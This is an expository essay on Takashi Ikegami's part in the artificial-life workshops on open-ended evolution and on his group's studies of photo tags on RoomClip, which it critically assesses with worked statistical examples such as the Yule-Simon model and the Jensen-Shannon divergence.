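# Takashi Ikegami and the Open-Ended Evolution Workshops

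## The workshops, the 2016 paper and Ikegami's role

Open-ended evolution (OEE) is evolution that keeps producing new forms, and on some definitions more complex ones, without settling into a stable state. The usual example is life on Earth, which has produced new species for about four billion years and, most scientists think, has not stopped. Most of the literature on OEE comes from artificial life (ALife), the study of life by building systems with lifelike behaviour in software, machines or chemistry. ALife researchers want to build a system that keeps producing new forms in the same way, but they have found it very hard. In 2021 the computer scientist Susan Stepney, in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, called it a "major and as yet unachieved goal" of the field.

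Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, shows what tends to go wrong. Its organisms were computer programs that copied themselves, and Ray gave them no explicit fitness function (a score to maximise). Evolution could in principle go anywhere, but each run eventually reached stasis. According to *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016), the only variations that still appeared were selectively neutral, meaning that they made no difference to an organism's success. Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, and others later compared a Tierra-like system called Evita with the fossil record. By their measure, diversity was unbounded in the fossil record but bounded in Evita.

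Takashi Ikegami is an ALife researcher at the University of Tokyo. On his laboratory's website he describes more than twenty years of work on the evolution of genetic codes, mutation rates and cooperation, followed by a turn towards building artificial life "in the real world", partly with an android called Alter3. His connection with OEE is older than the workshops. He co-wrote "Open Problems in Artificial Life" (2000) with Bedau, Ray and six others. *Open-Ended Evolution and Open-Endedness* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites that paper for OEE's standing as a grand challenge of the field. People still work from the 2000 paper's list of problems. The organisers of a workshop on the evolution of learning at ALIFE 2026, the field's main conference, took their starting question from it.

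### Four workshops

The first Workshop on Open-Ended Evolution took place in York in July 2015, during the European Conference on Artificial Life. Ikegami gave one of the 14 talks, "A New Design Principle for Open-Ended Evolution", about the tags that users attach to pictures on a photo-sharing site. He also co-authored the 2016 paper that came out of the meeting.

The second workshop followed in Cancún in July 2016. Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues contributed a two-page paper to it, *Open-Endedness* (2016), which sorts novelty into variation, innovation and emergence. It is unclear what Ikegami did at Cancún, if anything, because no record of a talk, a paper or an organising role has turned up.

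The third workshop was held at the ALIFE 2018 conference in Tokyo. The University of Tsukuba announced in *Paper accepted at Third Workshop on Open-Ended Evolution (OEE3)* (2018) that the workshop had accepted "How Novelty is Created in a Web Service", by Ikegami, Mizuki Oka and Yasuhiro Hashimoto. Ikegami is also the first-named editor of the *Proceedings for ALIFE 2018*, but that role was for the whole conference, and no record has turned up of whether he helped to organise the workshop itself.

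In 2019, two special issues of the journal *Artificial Life* grew out of the Tokyo meeting. Ikegami was one of seven guest editors, with Norman Packard, Bedau, Alastair Channon, Steen Rasmussen, Kenneth Stanley and Tim Taylor, and he co-wrote two of the articles. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019), which covers both issues, added a new category of OEE, semantic evolution, which Ikegami and his co-authors had suggested in one of those articles. Ikegami was among the editors who adopted the category, so its inclusion is not an outside endorsement of his work.

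The fourth workshop ran online on 22 July 2021 (Taylor, 2021, *Schedule for the Fourth Workshop on Open-Ended Evolution*). The conference's *Special Sessions* page on robot100.cz lists Bedau, Packard, Channon and Taylor as the organisers. Ikegami was not an organiser. His laboratory lists a paper of his from that year, on whether mutual imitation can generate OEE, under the conference proceedings, so it is unclear whether he presented it in the workshop. The conference also gave him a lifetime achievement award.

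Taylor wrote in the *Call for Papers released for the Fourth Workshop on Open-Ended Evolution* (2021) that the meeting would start planning a book of collected papers. A third special issue appeared in 2024, edited by the four organisers of the online workshop, without Ikegami. In the *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) refer to the "first four" workshops, which sounds as if they expected a fifth. The workshop lists for ALIFE 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not include one. The conferences have continued to cover open-endedness, with a session of five papers in 2024 and a keynote by Jeff Clune on open-ended algorithms in 2026.

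### Who wrote the 2016 paper

The York workshop had two sessions. In the first, the 14 speakers each took on one or more of five tasks: defining key concepts, producing models, finding measures, demonstrating examples and naming research milestones. The second was an open discussion among the speakers and other attendees. The resulting paper has 25 authors. According to a note on its first page, Taylor, Bedau and Channon were the main writers, the other 11 speakers, including Ikegami, supplied material and comments, and the remaining 11 authors had contributed to the discussions, in York or online afterwards.

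The paper's summary of Ikegami's talk is fair evidence of what he argued in York. But its general conclusions came out of a group discussion, and three other people wrote most of the text, so one cannot quote those conclusions as his personal views.

The paper sometimes departed from the views of even its main writers. In his talk, Channon questioned whether growing complexity should count as a sign of OEE, because if complexity is part of the definition, nobody can ask whether OEE *causes* complexity to grow. The paper he then helped to write has growing complexity as one of its two main headings. Wolfgang Banzhaf had argued that unbounded novelty was enough without unbounded complexity, while Nathaniel Virgo had characterised OEE in terms of increasing complexity.

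Taylor and colleagues conclude that there is more than one interesting kind of OEE, so no single definition is the right one, and people who discuss OEE should specify which kind they mean. This pluralism may partly have been a way for 25 people to agree on one paper, but it is also useful in practice. Tierra, a bacterial culture and a website may each keep producing something, and asking what kind of thing each produces is more informative than asking whether it is "really" open-ended.

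### Hallmarks

The group's other main conclusion was that researchers should distinguish hallmarks from mechanisms. A hallmark is an observable sign that a system is undergoing some kind of OEE, and a mechanism is a hypothesised cause of that hallmark or a necessary condition for it. Without this distinction, researchers can easily mistake evidence that a system keeps producing new things for evidence of why it does.

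Taylor and colleagues sort the hallmarks into two families. One is ongoing adaptive novelty, where an adaptive novelty is a new feature that also helps its bearer persist or spread. It includes the continuing appearance of:

- new adaptations, the simplest case;
- new kinds of entities, for instance when parts assemble into wholes with new properties;
- major transitions, in which entities that used to reproduce on their own become parts of a larger whole and can reproduce only as part of it;
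- improvements in the ability to evolve, known as the evolution of evolvability.

The other family is ongoing growth of complexity. The entities themselves may become more complex, judged by the most complex entity in the population rather than the average one. Or their interactions may become more complex while the entities stay the same, as when an ecosystem's food web grows more intricate.

OEE must be ongoing, so one new adaptation or one major transition, however impressive, does not qualify. A steady supply of adaptations is not enough either. Channon gave the example of variable-length strings of bits in an environment that favours longer strings, where new adaptations keep coming for as long as the strings can grow. Nobody finds this interesting, so he wanted a further requirement, a sustained increase in some measure of accumulated adaptive success. He had in mind measures developed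 by Bedau and Packard, which track the components of a system over time and treat their persistence as evidence that they are useful. His own system Geb, a simulated world of agents that evolve against each other, passes that test.

The 2019 editors admitted that the list has flaws. A new kind of entity may exist because it has a new adaptation, and it may also be more complex, so a single event can fit three of the list's categories. Packard and colleagues replaced the list with four "Tokyo categories": interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, the evolution of evolvability, major transitions, and semantic evolution. These are tidier, but they rely on the word "interesting" where the old list relied on "adaptive", and the editors themselves call "interesting" vague and subjective. They also report that they reached no consensus on how best to categorise OEE, so Ikegami's name on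 their overview, like his name on the York paper, is not a personal statement.

### Can a finite system be open-ended?

Every computer has finite memory and every experiment ends, so when a system stops producing novelty, the cause could be a limit in the system's design or merely a lack of memory. David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, proposed a way to distinguish the two, which he calls indefinite scalability and describes as "supporting open-ended computational growth without requiring substantial re-engineering".

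The test is roughly to run the system until some quantity of interest, such as the number of different entities, reaches a ceiling. The next step is to raise physical limits, such as memory or population size, and run the same design again for long enough. If the ceiling rises, this step is repeated. In an indefinitely scalable system, the ceiling would keep rising without end, given sufficient increases in the limits. If the ceiling stays the same, more hardware will not fix the problem.

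Channon later applied this to Geb. Packard and colleagues summarise his result: the complexity of the most complex individual rises with the logarithm of the world's length or of the maximum number of neurons per individual, whichever is lower. Written out, with L for the length, N for the neuron limit and constants a and b, that is roughly

C ≈ a + b · log(min(L, N)).

Complexity in Geb keeps rising as both limits go up, but very slowly, because each doubling adds only the same fixed amount. Going from a limit of one million to two million adds no more than going from one thousand to two thousand.

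No finite number of runs can prove that a system scales indefinitely, and Taylor and colleagues accept this. They suggest more modest claims, such as that a quantity kept rising up to a stated number of generations, or that it rose each time the experimenters raised a limit to a stated value. Researchers can also test whether a bounded or an unbounded curve fits the data better. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, an unbounded power law fits the growth in fitness best. This is decent evidence, although the curve could still fail to fit later generations.

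The outlook is worse for major transitions. Each transition produces fewer, larger and slower individuals, and Ackley observed that a finite world would end up with a single individual that lives forever. This is one reason the group preferred "ongoing" to the more common "perpetual".

### Quantitative and qualitative novelty

Near the end of the paper, Taylor and colleagues distinguish quantitative novelty, which falls within a class of possibilities fixed in advance, from qualitative novelty, which falls outside any such class. This distinction bears directly on Ikegami's work. Researchers can recognise and count each new instance of quantitative novelty because they already know the class.

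Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as molecules, illustrates the difference between quantitative and qualitative novelty. New molecular species keep appearing in it and bind to one another with new strengths. A new binding strength is a new value of a known quantity, so it counts as quantitative novelty. Whether any single species is new in a deeper sense remains open. But in some runs several species form a hypercycle, a loop of mutual support that persists for long periods, and Taylor and colleagues call that a qualitatively new organisation.

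Many of the York examples were quantitative, and the paper classes Ikegami's tag combinations that way too. This may reflect the available methods as much as the systems. Researchers need categories to compute statistics, and if they fix the categories beforehand, they don't count anything outside them. Ackley objected to the standard measures because anyone who specifies the components of interest at the start will miss a major transition, which creates new kinds of components. In the 2019 special issues, Bedau and others tried to avoid this problem in patent records by having a learning algorithm find clusters of technologies as the data came in, instead of naming the clusters first.

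The distinction is less clear than it appears, because whether something lies outside "any" predetermined class depends on how broadly the class is defined. Every possible program for a given computer is a string of bits, so if the class is all strings of bits, no program could be qualitatively new. Taylor and colleagues concede that the field needs clearer criteria.

### Do the known mechanisms suffice?

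The discussion in York focused more on hallmarks, and the paper covers mechanisms in much less depth. Natural selection is an obvious candidate, but it is not enough on its own, since Tierra had it and still reached stasis. Other proposals were a large enough population, a long enough run and a large enough space of possible forms, but these are necessary conditions at best. The same phenomenon can also be both a hallmark and a mechanism. A major transition is a hallmark of one kind of OEE and may also cause another, because it opens the way to many further adaptations.

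The participants disagreed about whether biologists and ALife researchers already know enough to explain each kind of OEE. Some conjectured that certain kinds, such as major transitions, require a fundamentally new mechanism. Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex and some others preferred to assume that ALife systems are unbounded by default and may just need more time and larger worlds, which would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a system is stuck. Others thought that the systems lacked important enabling conditions, in which case more computing time would not end the stasis.

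Later meetings did not settle this. In 2019 the seven editors, including Ikegami, wrote that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer a system as open-ended as biological evolution. In 2024 Channon and colleagues found considerable agreement on the hallmarks of open-endedness but less on what produces them. Ikegami's proposal at York had addressed that second question. His "design principle" was a claim about what sustains novelty, based on evidence from people tagging photographs.

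## The York talk: new tags on a photo-sharing site

The evidence behind Ikegami's York talk is in a short paper from the same conference, *Open-ended evolution in a web system* (2015). Oka, Hashimoto and Ikegami studied RoomClip, a Japanese website where people post photos of their homes and tag them with words of their own choosing (a "social tagging system"). They argued that good tags prompt people to take new photos, which bring more new tags.

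The phrase "design principle" appears in the talk's title but not in the paper. Ikegami was probably referring to genotype-phenotype mapping, which Oka and colleagues conclude is "a powerful mechanism" for creating and maintaining OEE.

### RoomClip and its data

RoomClip launched in April 2012 and had about 410,000 users three years later. According to The Bridge, a startup news site, its chief executive described the main users as women in their twenties and thirties. The researchers had every post, tag, like and follow from April 2012 to April 2015, so they could trace each tag back to its first use. Biologists can rarely do this with a trait in the fossil record.

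Ikegami, Hashimoto and Oka (2019) explain in *Open-ended Evolution and a Mechanism of Novelties in Web Services* that only the person who posts a photo on RoomClip can tag it. This matters for the argument because a tag can then spread only if other people put it on their own photos. Taylor and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they describe a site where some users upload photos and other users tag them.

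### Photos as phenotypes, tags as genotypes

An organism's genotype is its set of genes, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from them. Oka and colleagues treat a photo as a phenotype and its set of tags as the genotype.

They then use the tags to work out which photos are related. For two photos with tag sets A and B, the measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags on either photo:

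J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one photo has the tags "kitchen", "white" and "shelf", and another has "kitchen", "white", "plants" and "DIY". They share two of their five different tags, so J = 0.4. Linking photos with a high overlap gives a family tree. Oka and colleagues call this "one trial", since the same data could yield many different trees. They report that certain photos or sets of tags sped up the branching, but do not show a tree or name the photos or tags.

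The analogy has two weak points. First, overlap measures similarity, and similar photos need not have a common ancestor, since two people who have never seen each other's photos can both write "white" and "kitchen". Second, genes help to build a body, whereas people usually choose tags to describe a photo they have already taken. For tags to work like genes, people would have to take photos *because of* the tags, at least some of the time.

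### The proposed loop

Oka and colleagues think that this does happen. Their loop has roughly four steps:

1. A user invents a tag that goes well with many existing tags.
2. Other users see it and think of new combinations that include it.
3. They take and post photos to fit those combinations.
4. The extra photos make the site livelier and give people more occasions to invent tags, some of which also combine well.

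They call a tag that starts this off an "innovative tag". In the abstract they write that they "found" that OEE arises from such tags, but in the discussion they call the loop a hypothesis, which is more accurate.

The site's vocabulary of tags kept growing. About 5% of the tags on each posted photo were new to the site, so if a typical photo had five tags, a new one would appear about once every four photos. The average number of tags per photo also rose. The oldest and newest tags were heavily used, while most of those in between had fallen out of use. Oka and colleagues infer that people combine old tags with new ones, although these totals cannot show whether the two appear on the same photo.

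They count the system as open-ended if it keeps creating new tags. This test is easy to pass, because a misspelled word is a new tag. Any growing website where people can type what they like would probably pass, and so would Channon's ever-longer bit strings.

### Measuring activity with a Hawkes process

To measure how lively the site was, Oka and colleagues used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are likes. In its standard form, the rate at which user k likes photos at time t is

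λₖ(t) = μₖ(t) + Σ hₖⱼ(t − tᵢ).

The base rate μₖ(t) is the rate at which user k would give likes regardless of earlier likes. The sum runs over all earlier likes, each given by some user j at a time tᵢ, and hₖⱼ is how much such a like raises user k's rate after a delay of t − tᵢ.

Oka and colleagues fitted this model to users who had posted more than 300 photos. The influence term was small at first but showed sharp bursts after about July 2013. Taylor and colleagues add that Ikegami described in his talk an event resembling a phase transition, in which the typical size of social networks on the site and the amount each user tagged suddenly increased.

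Later work examined how close the site came to a critical point, where each like triggers, on average, exactly one more. If each like triggers n others on average, and n is below 1, a spontaneous like leads to 1/(1 − n) likes in total, counting itself. That is 2 likes when n is 0.5, 10 when n is 0.9 and 100 when n is 0.99, so a small change in n near the critical point can greatly change the total. Ikegami (2017), in *A Mechanism of Collective Intelligence and Evolution*, reported that RoomClip tended to move towards this point over time, and compared this to the older idea of evolution towards the "edge of chaos". Two years later, Ikegami and colleagues suggested that the service stays near the critical point and is therefore sensitive to its users' reactions. This is an interpretation of the fit, and they do not identify anything that would keep the service there.

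### What caused the rise in activity?

Oka and Ikegami report in *Vitality Indexes in the Web Services* (2016) that the number of users did not necessarily jump around July 2013, and Ikegami wrote in 2017 that the site's activity had shifted several times independently of its growth curve. This counts against a sudden influx of users. Growth in users, the simplest explanation, could still be responsible, because a number that rises smoothly can cross a threshold, as when a forest becomes just dense enough for fire to spread. Ikegami raises that possibility, and Oka and Ikegami hypothesize that a network of users may have a critical size beyond which activity takes off.

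The company could also have caused the rise. In 2019 Ikegami and colleagues discussed a point at which posting on these services speeds up, and conceded that changes to the service might explain it. For instance, companies often introduce search engine optimisation, which brings in visitors. The researchers also thought the speed-up might correspond to the critical point in the Hawkes analysis, but the dates do not match well. They put RoomClip's speed-up at roughly 100 to 150 weeks after launch, between early 2014 and early 2015, while the bursts began in mid-2013.

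The base rate gives another reason for doubt. In *Modeling Temporal Dynamics on Social Media* (2015), Oka and Ikegami separate posts that come from interaction between users and posts with other causes, such as a user's own motives, a feature on the site's front page or news coverage. The base rate covers the second group. In 2016 they fitted the model to posts and found that the base rate rose sharply after July 2013, along with the influence term. So something besides mutual influence probably changed around then. A dated list of changes to the site and of its press coverage would help identify what, but neither the 2015 York paper nor the 2016 analysis compares the bursts with such a list.

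The biggest gap is that neither fit includes tags, so even if the users' influence on one another caused the bursts, tags may have played no part. The rise in tagging that Ikegami reported in York is consistent with the loop, but it could equally result from the higher activity. A better test would check whether people post more photos after a promising tag appears than after a similar tag that fails to catch on. Oka and colleagues report no such test, so their data fit the proposed loop but give little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

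### The core and the periphery

*Life as an emergent phenomenon* (2017), by Ikegami, Oka, Hashimoto and two others, combined a study of simulated swarms with more work on photo tags, this time on which users produce the new ones.

Oka and Ikegami had described the method a year earlier. They took the 1,493 users who had posted at least 100 times, compared how often each of them used each tag, and linked the most similar pairs, keeping about 1% of the possible links. The resulting network had a dense core and a periphery of users with only one or two links. The core contained cliques, groups in which every member is linked to every other. Larger cliques tended to produce new tags at a higher rate, and people used those tags more often. The 2017 paper concludes that novelty comes from a large, structured network and does not arise at random. It relates this to Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible",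 the set of new things one step away from what already exists.

This result is shaky. Ikegami warned in his 2017 account that the rate of new tags did not always rise with clique size and that the pattern needed further checking. In 2019 he and his colleagues counted only new words that more than 100 other users had taken up, and found relatively low novelty in the core and high novelty among isolated users. They still maintained that large cliques produce more novelty.

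A link means that two people use similar words, so a clique may not be a group of people who influence each other. Oka and Ikegami also found that larger cliques produced more tags in a network based on likes, which are better evidence of contact. But frequent posting and tagging could still be the cause of the larger cliques, if people who post and tag a lot also attract more likes.

### Do the people supply the novelty?

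In the 2016 workshop paper, Taylor and colleagues counted the site's new combinations of tags as ongoing new adaptations, though only "at a quantitative level". Even this may be generous, because an adaptation has to be useful, and Ikegami and colleagues admitted in 2019 that they had not managed to measure any advantage to the community of users.

Ikegami's group has since studied units larger than a single combination. In *Exploring Cultural Evolution Through Modular Dynamics in Temporal Hashtag Networks*, Hashimoto, Sato and Ikegami (2026) analysed four years of data from a major photo-sharing platform and separated groups of hashtags that stay together from hashtags that drift between groups. If one of the stable groups began to spread or die out as a unit, there would be a stronger case for calling it a new *kind* of entity.

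Taylor and colleagues also called the role of the human users "a complicating factor", because people supply both the tags and the photos. They did not develop the point, but if people think up every new word, RoomClip may simply be recording human creativity.

An older kind of web experiment avoids this problem. *WebAL Comes of Age*, by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, describes a 1994 project in which a program evolved images and visitors to a website rated them. The visitors did the selecting, but the program produced the variation, so we can credit it with the new images. On RoomClip, users do both, though the company supplied some starter tags and displays everyone's photos.

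The objection would also apply to patents, since people think of every invention. The 2016 paper lists patented technology as a possible case of OEE without the same warning. Omitting it is defensible if the aim is to study open-endedness wherever it occurs, and by that standard RoomClip is a fair subject too. But Ikegami had offered a design principle, and an engineer who wants to build an open-ended system needs to know how much of the novelty would remain without people.

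In their 2019 paper, Ikegami and colleagues treat each tag as a species and people as "a hidden environmental resource". They argue that users' preferences change the web service, which in turn changes those preferences. They call this loop a third mechanism of open-ended evolution, besides those in genetic systems and human technology.

This argument has some merit. Viruses evolve even though they cannot copy themselves without a host cell, and tags might depend on people in a similar way. But people choose new tags on purpose, with some idea of what will look good or attract attention, whereas a host cell does not design better viruses. Calling people a resource places the main source of variation in the environment without explaining where the novelty comes from.

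It is also hard to see why this is a *third* mechanism. Ikegami and colleagues' own example from human technology is the same kind of loop, in which better transistors lead to better smartphones, which change how people communicate, which creates demand for new transistors.

So the reply mostly changes the question. If the system includes both the people and the website, then RoomClip did keep producing new tags for as long as the researchers watched, and it is reasonable to study how. But the reply does not settle whether the website adds anything to what its users would have invented anyway.

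There is a little evidence that the website affects the rate of new tags. Oka and Ikegami found in 2016 that this rate stayed nearly constant on RoomClip, unlike on the photo site Flickr and the bookmarking site Delicious. They attribute such differences to why people use tags, which on RoomClip is mostly to attract attention and less to sort things. But the three sites also have different users, and a year later Ikegami described RoomClip's rate as falling over time. A more convincing test would be an experiment that hides other people's tags from a random half of the users and checks whether that half invents fewer new ones.

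## Combinations of tags and changing meanings

In 2015 Oka, Hashimoto and Ikegami counted a web service as open-ended if it kept creating new tags. A random process can also keep creating new tags, without users or photos. The standard example is the Yule-Simon model, which researchers often use to describe tagging. The statistician Udny Yule devised it in the 1920s to explain how many species each genus contains, and Herbert Simon later adapted it to other subjects.

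The model builds a sequence of tags one step at a time. With a fixed probability α, the next tag is brand new. Otherwise the model copies a randomly chosen earlier entry, so common tags tend to become more common. If tag i has appeared kᵢ times among the N entries so far, the chance that it comes next is

P(i) = (1 − α) · kᵢ / N.

*How the nature of web services drives vocabulary creation in social tagging* (Sato, Oka and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sequence A, B, A, A, B, C, B, A. If the model copies an old tag at the next step, the probability of picking A is 4/8, B 3/8 and C 1/8.

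With α at 5%, the model produces about 50,000 different tags in a million steps, and it would keep producing new ones for as long as it ran. So it passes the 2015 test by chance alone. Oka and colleagues noted that the model describes the growth of RoomClip's vocabulary well. This weakens their case, because growth that a random process can reproduce is not evidence of anything more interesting.

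Channon had warned in York that a system can trivially keep producing new adaptive traits. Yule-Simon tags are an even clearer case of trivial novelty than his bit strings, since they are not adaptive at all. Packard and colleagues discuss a similar model by Hintze, which endlessly generates new entities that are all statistically much alike.

Real tagging differs from the Yule-Simon model in its details. Sato and colleagues, including Ikegami, checked whether the share of new tags in a post depends on how many tags it has. Under the model, it should not. On RoomClip and Instagram, the share of new tags fell as the number of tags rose, while Flickr showed no correlation and Delicious a weak positive one. They explain that people on RoomClip and Instagram tag photos so that others will find them, and nobody searches for a word that does not exist yet. This fits poorly with the 2015 idea that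 new tags drive the site. If most of the tags on a heavily tagged photo are old, any novelty is more likely to come from how the user combined them.

### From single tags to combinations

In their 2019 paper, Ikegami and colleagues call a new combination of existing tags "combinatorial novelty". They argue that it allows a system to keep producing new things even with a finite number of tags.

The number of possible combinations is certainly large. Choosing 5 tags from a vocabulary of 1,000, and ignoring their order, gives

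C(1000, 5) = (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

possible sets. RoomClip's users attached about 8.8 million tags in almost four years. At the average of about 4.5 tags per photo that Sato and colleagues report, that is roughly two million photos. At this pace, the users would need about 16 million years to try every set once.

Ikegami and colleagues write that the diversity of combinations "can grow exponentially". This is true if a photo can have any number of tags, because each tag added to the vocabulary then doubles the number of possible sets. If every photo has five tags, the growth is slower, though doubling the vocabulary still multiplies the number of sets by about 32.

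However, the triviality objection applies here too. If a program picked 5 of the 1,000 tags at random for each of two million photos, it would have nearly an 80% chance of never repeating a set. Almost every photo would carry a new combination, but none of the combinations would mean anything. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that sets of adaptive traits greatly increase the number of *potential* new adaptations, which leaves open whether a system finds the useful ones.

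### Do combinations make a system scalable?

Ikegami and colleagues propose that combinations overcome a system's lack of scalability. They expect their account to meet Ackley's criterion of indefinite scalability, so the limit on novelty should keep rising as physical limits rise.

A fixed vocabulary allows only a finite number of tag combinations. With 1,000 tags and five to a photo, there are 8.25 trillion possible sets, and adding memory or users doesn't raise that limit. Allowing any number of tags per photo raises it to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Banzhaf had made the general argument in York that the combinations available at any one level are bounded, so novelty can stay practically unbounded only if the number of levels grows.

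A real website is more likely to meet the criterion, because more users bring more words. But the claim then depends on a continuing supply of new tags. Combinations multiply the effect of these tags but do not replace them. It is fair to object that, in practice, no website will ever get near 8.25 trillion sets, but this only means that the space is large enough, and Taylor and colleagues treated a large space as at best a necessary condition for OEE.

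Evolution that searches a finite set of types must eventually run out of new ones. Sayama (2018), in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution*, found a cleaner way around this problem. Entities form groups of any size, and the same type can appear more than once in a group, as oxygen does in O₂. Even a single type then allows infinitely many groups. This does not work for tags, because writing "kitchen" twice on a photo adds nothing.

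Sayama tested the idea in a simulation called Hash Chemistry, in which particles of 1,000 types drift around a square. At each step, the program picks random groups of neighbouring particles and scores each group with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any data into an arbitrary-looking number. High-scoring groups tend to be copied, and low-scoring ones tend to disappear. In 50 runs of 2,000 steps each, there were soon no new single types left to appear, but the number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising at an almost constant rate.

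Sayama also ran a control in which fresh random numbers replaced the hash function, so that no group was consistently better than another. The population always died out within a few hundred steps, which is good evidence that selection sustained the original runs. However, a bounded curve fitted the size of the largest groups better than an unbounded one, probably because the simulation capped particle density. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) describes the original model as "somewhat bounded" in the growth of complexity. Physical limits still apply even when combinations remove a limit on the number of possible types.

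### New tags and new pairs became rarer

Ikegami and colleagues then looked at what people did on three websites. The RoomClip data came from the company, and the Delicious and Flickr data came from an earlier research project.

| Service | What users tag | Period from launch | Different tags | Total uses of tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious | Web bookmarks | Almost 4 years | 2.5 million | 140 million |
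| Flickr | Photos | Almost 2 years | 1.6 million | 110 million |
| RoomClip | Photos of homes | Almost 4 years | 330,000 | 8.8 million |

All three vocabularies kept growing, but the share of each day's posts that contained a new tag eventually fell to about 10% or below on every site. On RoomClip, this share peaked roughly 100 to 150 weeks after launch.

Novelty can continue even as this share falls. In these services the number of different tags grows roughly as tᵝ, where t is the total number of tag uses and β is between 0.7 and 1. At β = 0.7, ten times as many uses give about five times as many different tags. Each use is then half as likely to introduce a new tag, but the vocabulary can still grow without limit. The number of posts with new tags also rose, but only because people were posting more. If posting had levelled off, new tags would have become rarer in absolute terms too.

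The results for pairs are worse for the argument. When Ikegami and colleagues modified the Yule-Simon model to add a set of tags at each step, its rate of new pairs rose slightly, whereas the rate on the websites gradually declined. They explain that people do not pair tags at random, but tend to use new tags with other recent ones. In *Study on Social Tagging Dynamics in Online Photo-Sharing Services*, a report to a research funder, Hashimoto (2019) adds that people choose pairs mostly by the same rich-get-richer rule as single tags, but with a bias that depends on when each tag first appeared.

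The comparison shows that tagging has structure that the random model lacks. But the abstract of the 2019 paper presents new combinations as an index of OEE, and the random model scores higher on that index than the real websites. People produce fewer new pairs partly because they avoid senseless ones. A count of new combinations doesn't account for this, so it is a poor measure of open-endedness.

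Later work on other data supports this. In *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023) counted the first appearances of single items, pairs and triples in listening histories, books and the titles of scientific papers. In almost 20,000 English books, the number of different words grew with an average exponent of 0.57, and the number of different pairs of neighbouring words with an exponent of 0.85. New pairs can therefore keep appearing at a good rate until the end of a novel, even though a novel is not an open-ended system.

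Counting pairs is still informative. Di Bona and colleagues found that people who discovered new songs at the same pace could differ widely in how often they played songs in new sequences. Earlier models of discovery match the pace at which single new items appear, but they did not reproduce this difference. Di Bona and colleagues' model did, by assuming that the first use of a link between two items opens up further links. Oka and colleagues had proposed a similar idea for tags in 2015, though Di Bona and colleagues did not test their model on tags.

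### Inventors outside the communities

Ikegami and colleagues linked RoomClip users with similar vocabularies in a network and found that isolated users had a high rate of popular new tags. They drew the network at four increasingly strict thresholds for a link. As the threshold tightened, the network split more cleanly into communities, and its modularity, a measure of this division, rose from 0.35 to 0.56. The prolific inventors were outside these communities.

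The method itself may partly explain why outsiders appear more creative. Someone who invents many words has an unusual vocabulary, and a network that links people by vocabulary will tend to place that person at the edge. A network based on who follows whom would avoid this problem. The finding also gives little support to the paper's hypothesis that the development of communities speeds up novelty, unless communities matter mainly as an audience that takes up outsiders' words.

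### Measuring a change of meaning

Ikegami and colleagues call changes in the meaning of tags "a primary discovery" of their study. They identify a tag's meaning with the other tags that people put on the same posts. They count the tags that accompany a given tag in each of two weeks, convert the counts to shares, and compare the two distributions.

Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and s are the two distributions and q = (p + s)/2 is their average, then

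d(p, s) = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(s‖q)], where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The result is 0 if the two weeks have the same companions in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no companions in common.

Suppose a tag's companions in one week are half A and half B, and in a later week only B. The average distribution is then one quarter A and three quarters B. The first KL term is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂(⅔) ≈ 0.208, and the second is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415. Half their sum is about 0.31, so the tag's companions have changed noticeably but still overlap substantially.

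Ikegami and colleagues compared every week with every other week in this way. Most tags on all three sites came to appear with a stable set of other tags, as the tags for "cactus" and "candle" did on RoomClip. At the other extreme, "2004" on Flickr never did. A few tags, which they call "wandering", fell in between. Their main example is "sharetonsha-kai", slang from the Japanese island of Kyushu that combines "fashionable" with "club". It spread across western Japan and came to be used with many other tags, and this set of tags kept changing suddenly from one week to the next.

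The example of "2004" exposes a weakness in the measure, because the tags used with a given tag can change without its meaning changing. "2004" presumably meant the year throughout, and the tags used with it varied because people photographed all kinds of things that year. The same could be true of "sharetonsha-kai". If it worked as a badge for a group of users, the tags used with it would change as new people joined and photographed different rooms, even if its meaning stayed the same.

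Small samples can also exaggerate change. If a tag has 100 equally likely companions but appears on only two photos a week, each with one other tag, any two weeks have about a 96% chance of sharing no companions and scoring 1, even though the tag's use has not changed. As a site grows and its tags appear more often, this noise shrinks, so some tags may seem to settle only because there are more data. Shuffling a tag's posts among the weeks, while keeping the number per week the same, would show how much change to expect by chance, but Ikegami and colleagues report no such check.

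Hashimoto's funding report also considers the seasons as an explanation. Some tags changed in a way that could reflect the time of year, but others drifted in ways that the seasons did not explain. Neither the report nor the 2019 paper gives the number of those tags.

### Is a wandering tag evolving?

Even if some meanings do keep changing, this may not be open-ended evolution. A tag could alternate between two sets of companions forever and score highly from week to week without doing anything new after the first cycle. For ongoing novelty, each new meaning should differ from all the earlier ones. This would be easy to test, because the week-by-week comparisons contain the necessary information.

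Ikegami and colleagues compare a shift in a tag's meaning to pre-adaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function later serves another. They also compare it to speciation. They keep the 2015 analogy between tags and genes, and count a shift in meaning as the emergence of a new species. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they treat each tag as already being a species. A tag that starts appearing with different tags would then be an existing species in a new environment, and it is unclear why it should count as a new one.

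They also present their work as an example of adaptive novelty, because new combinations could open up new niches for the community of users. However, they did not measure any advantage, which is a serious gap because their own definition of OEE includes "progressive improvement in quality" as well as novelty. They showed change, and some new tags became popular, but popularity alone does not show that a tag was useful, since some tags become popular by luck under the Yule-Simon model.

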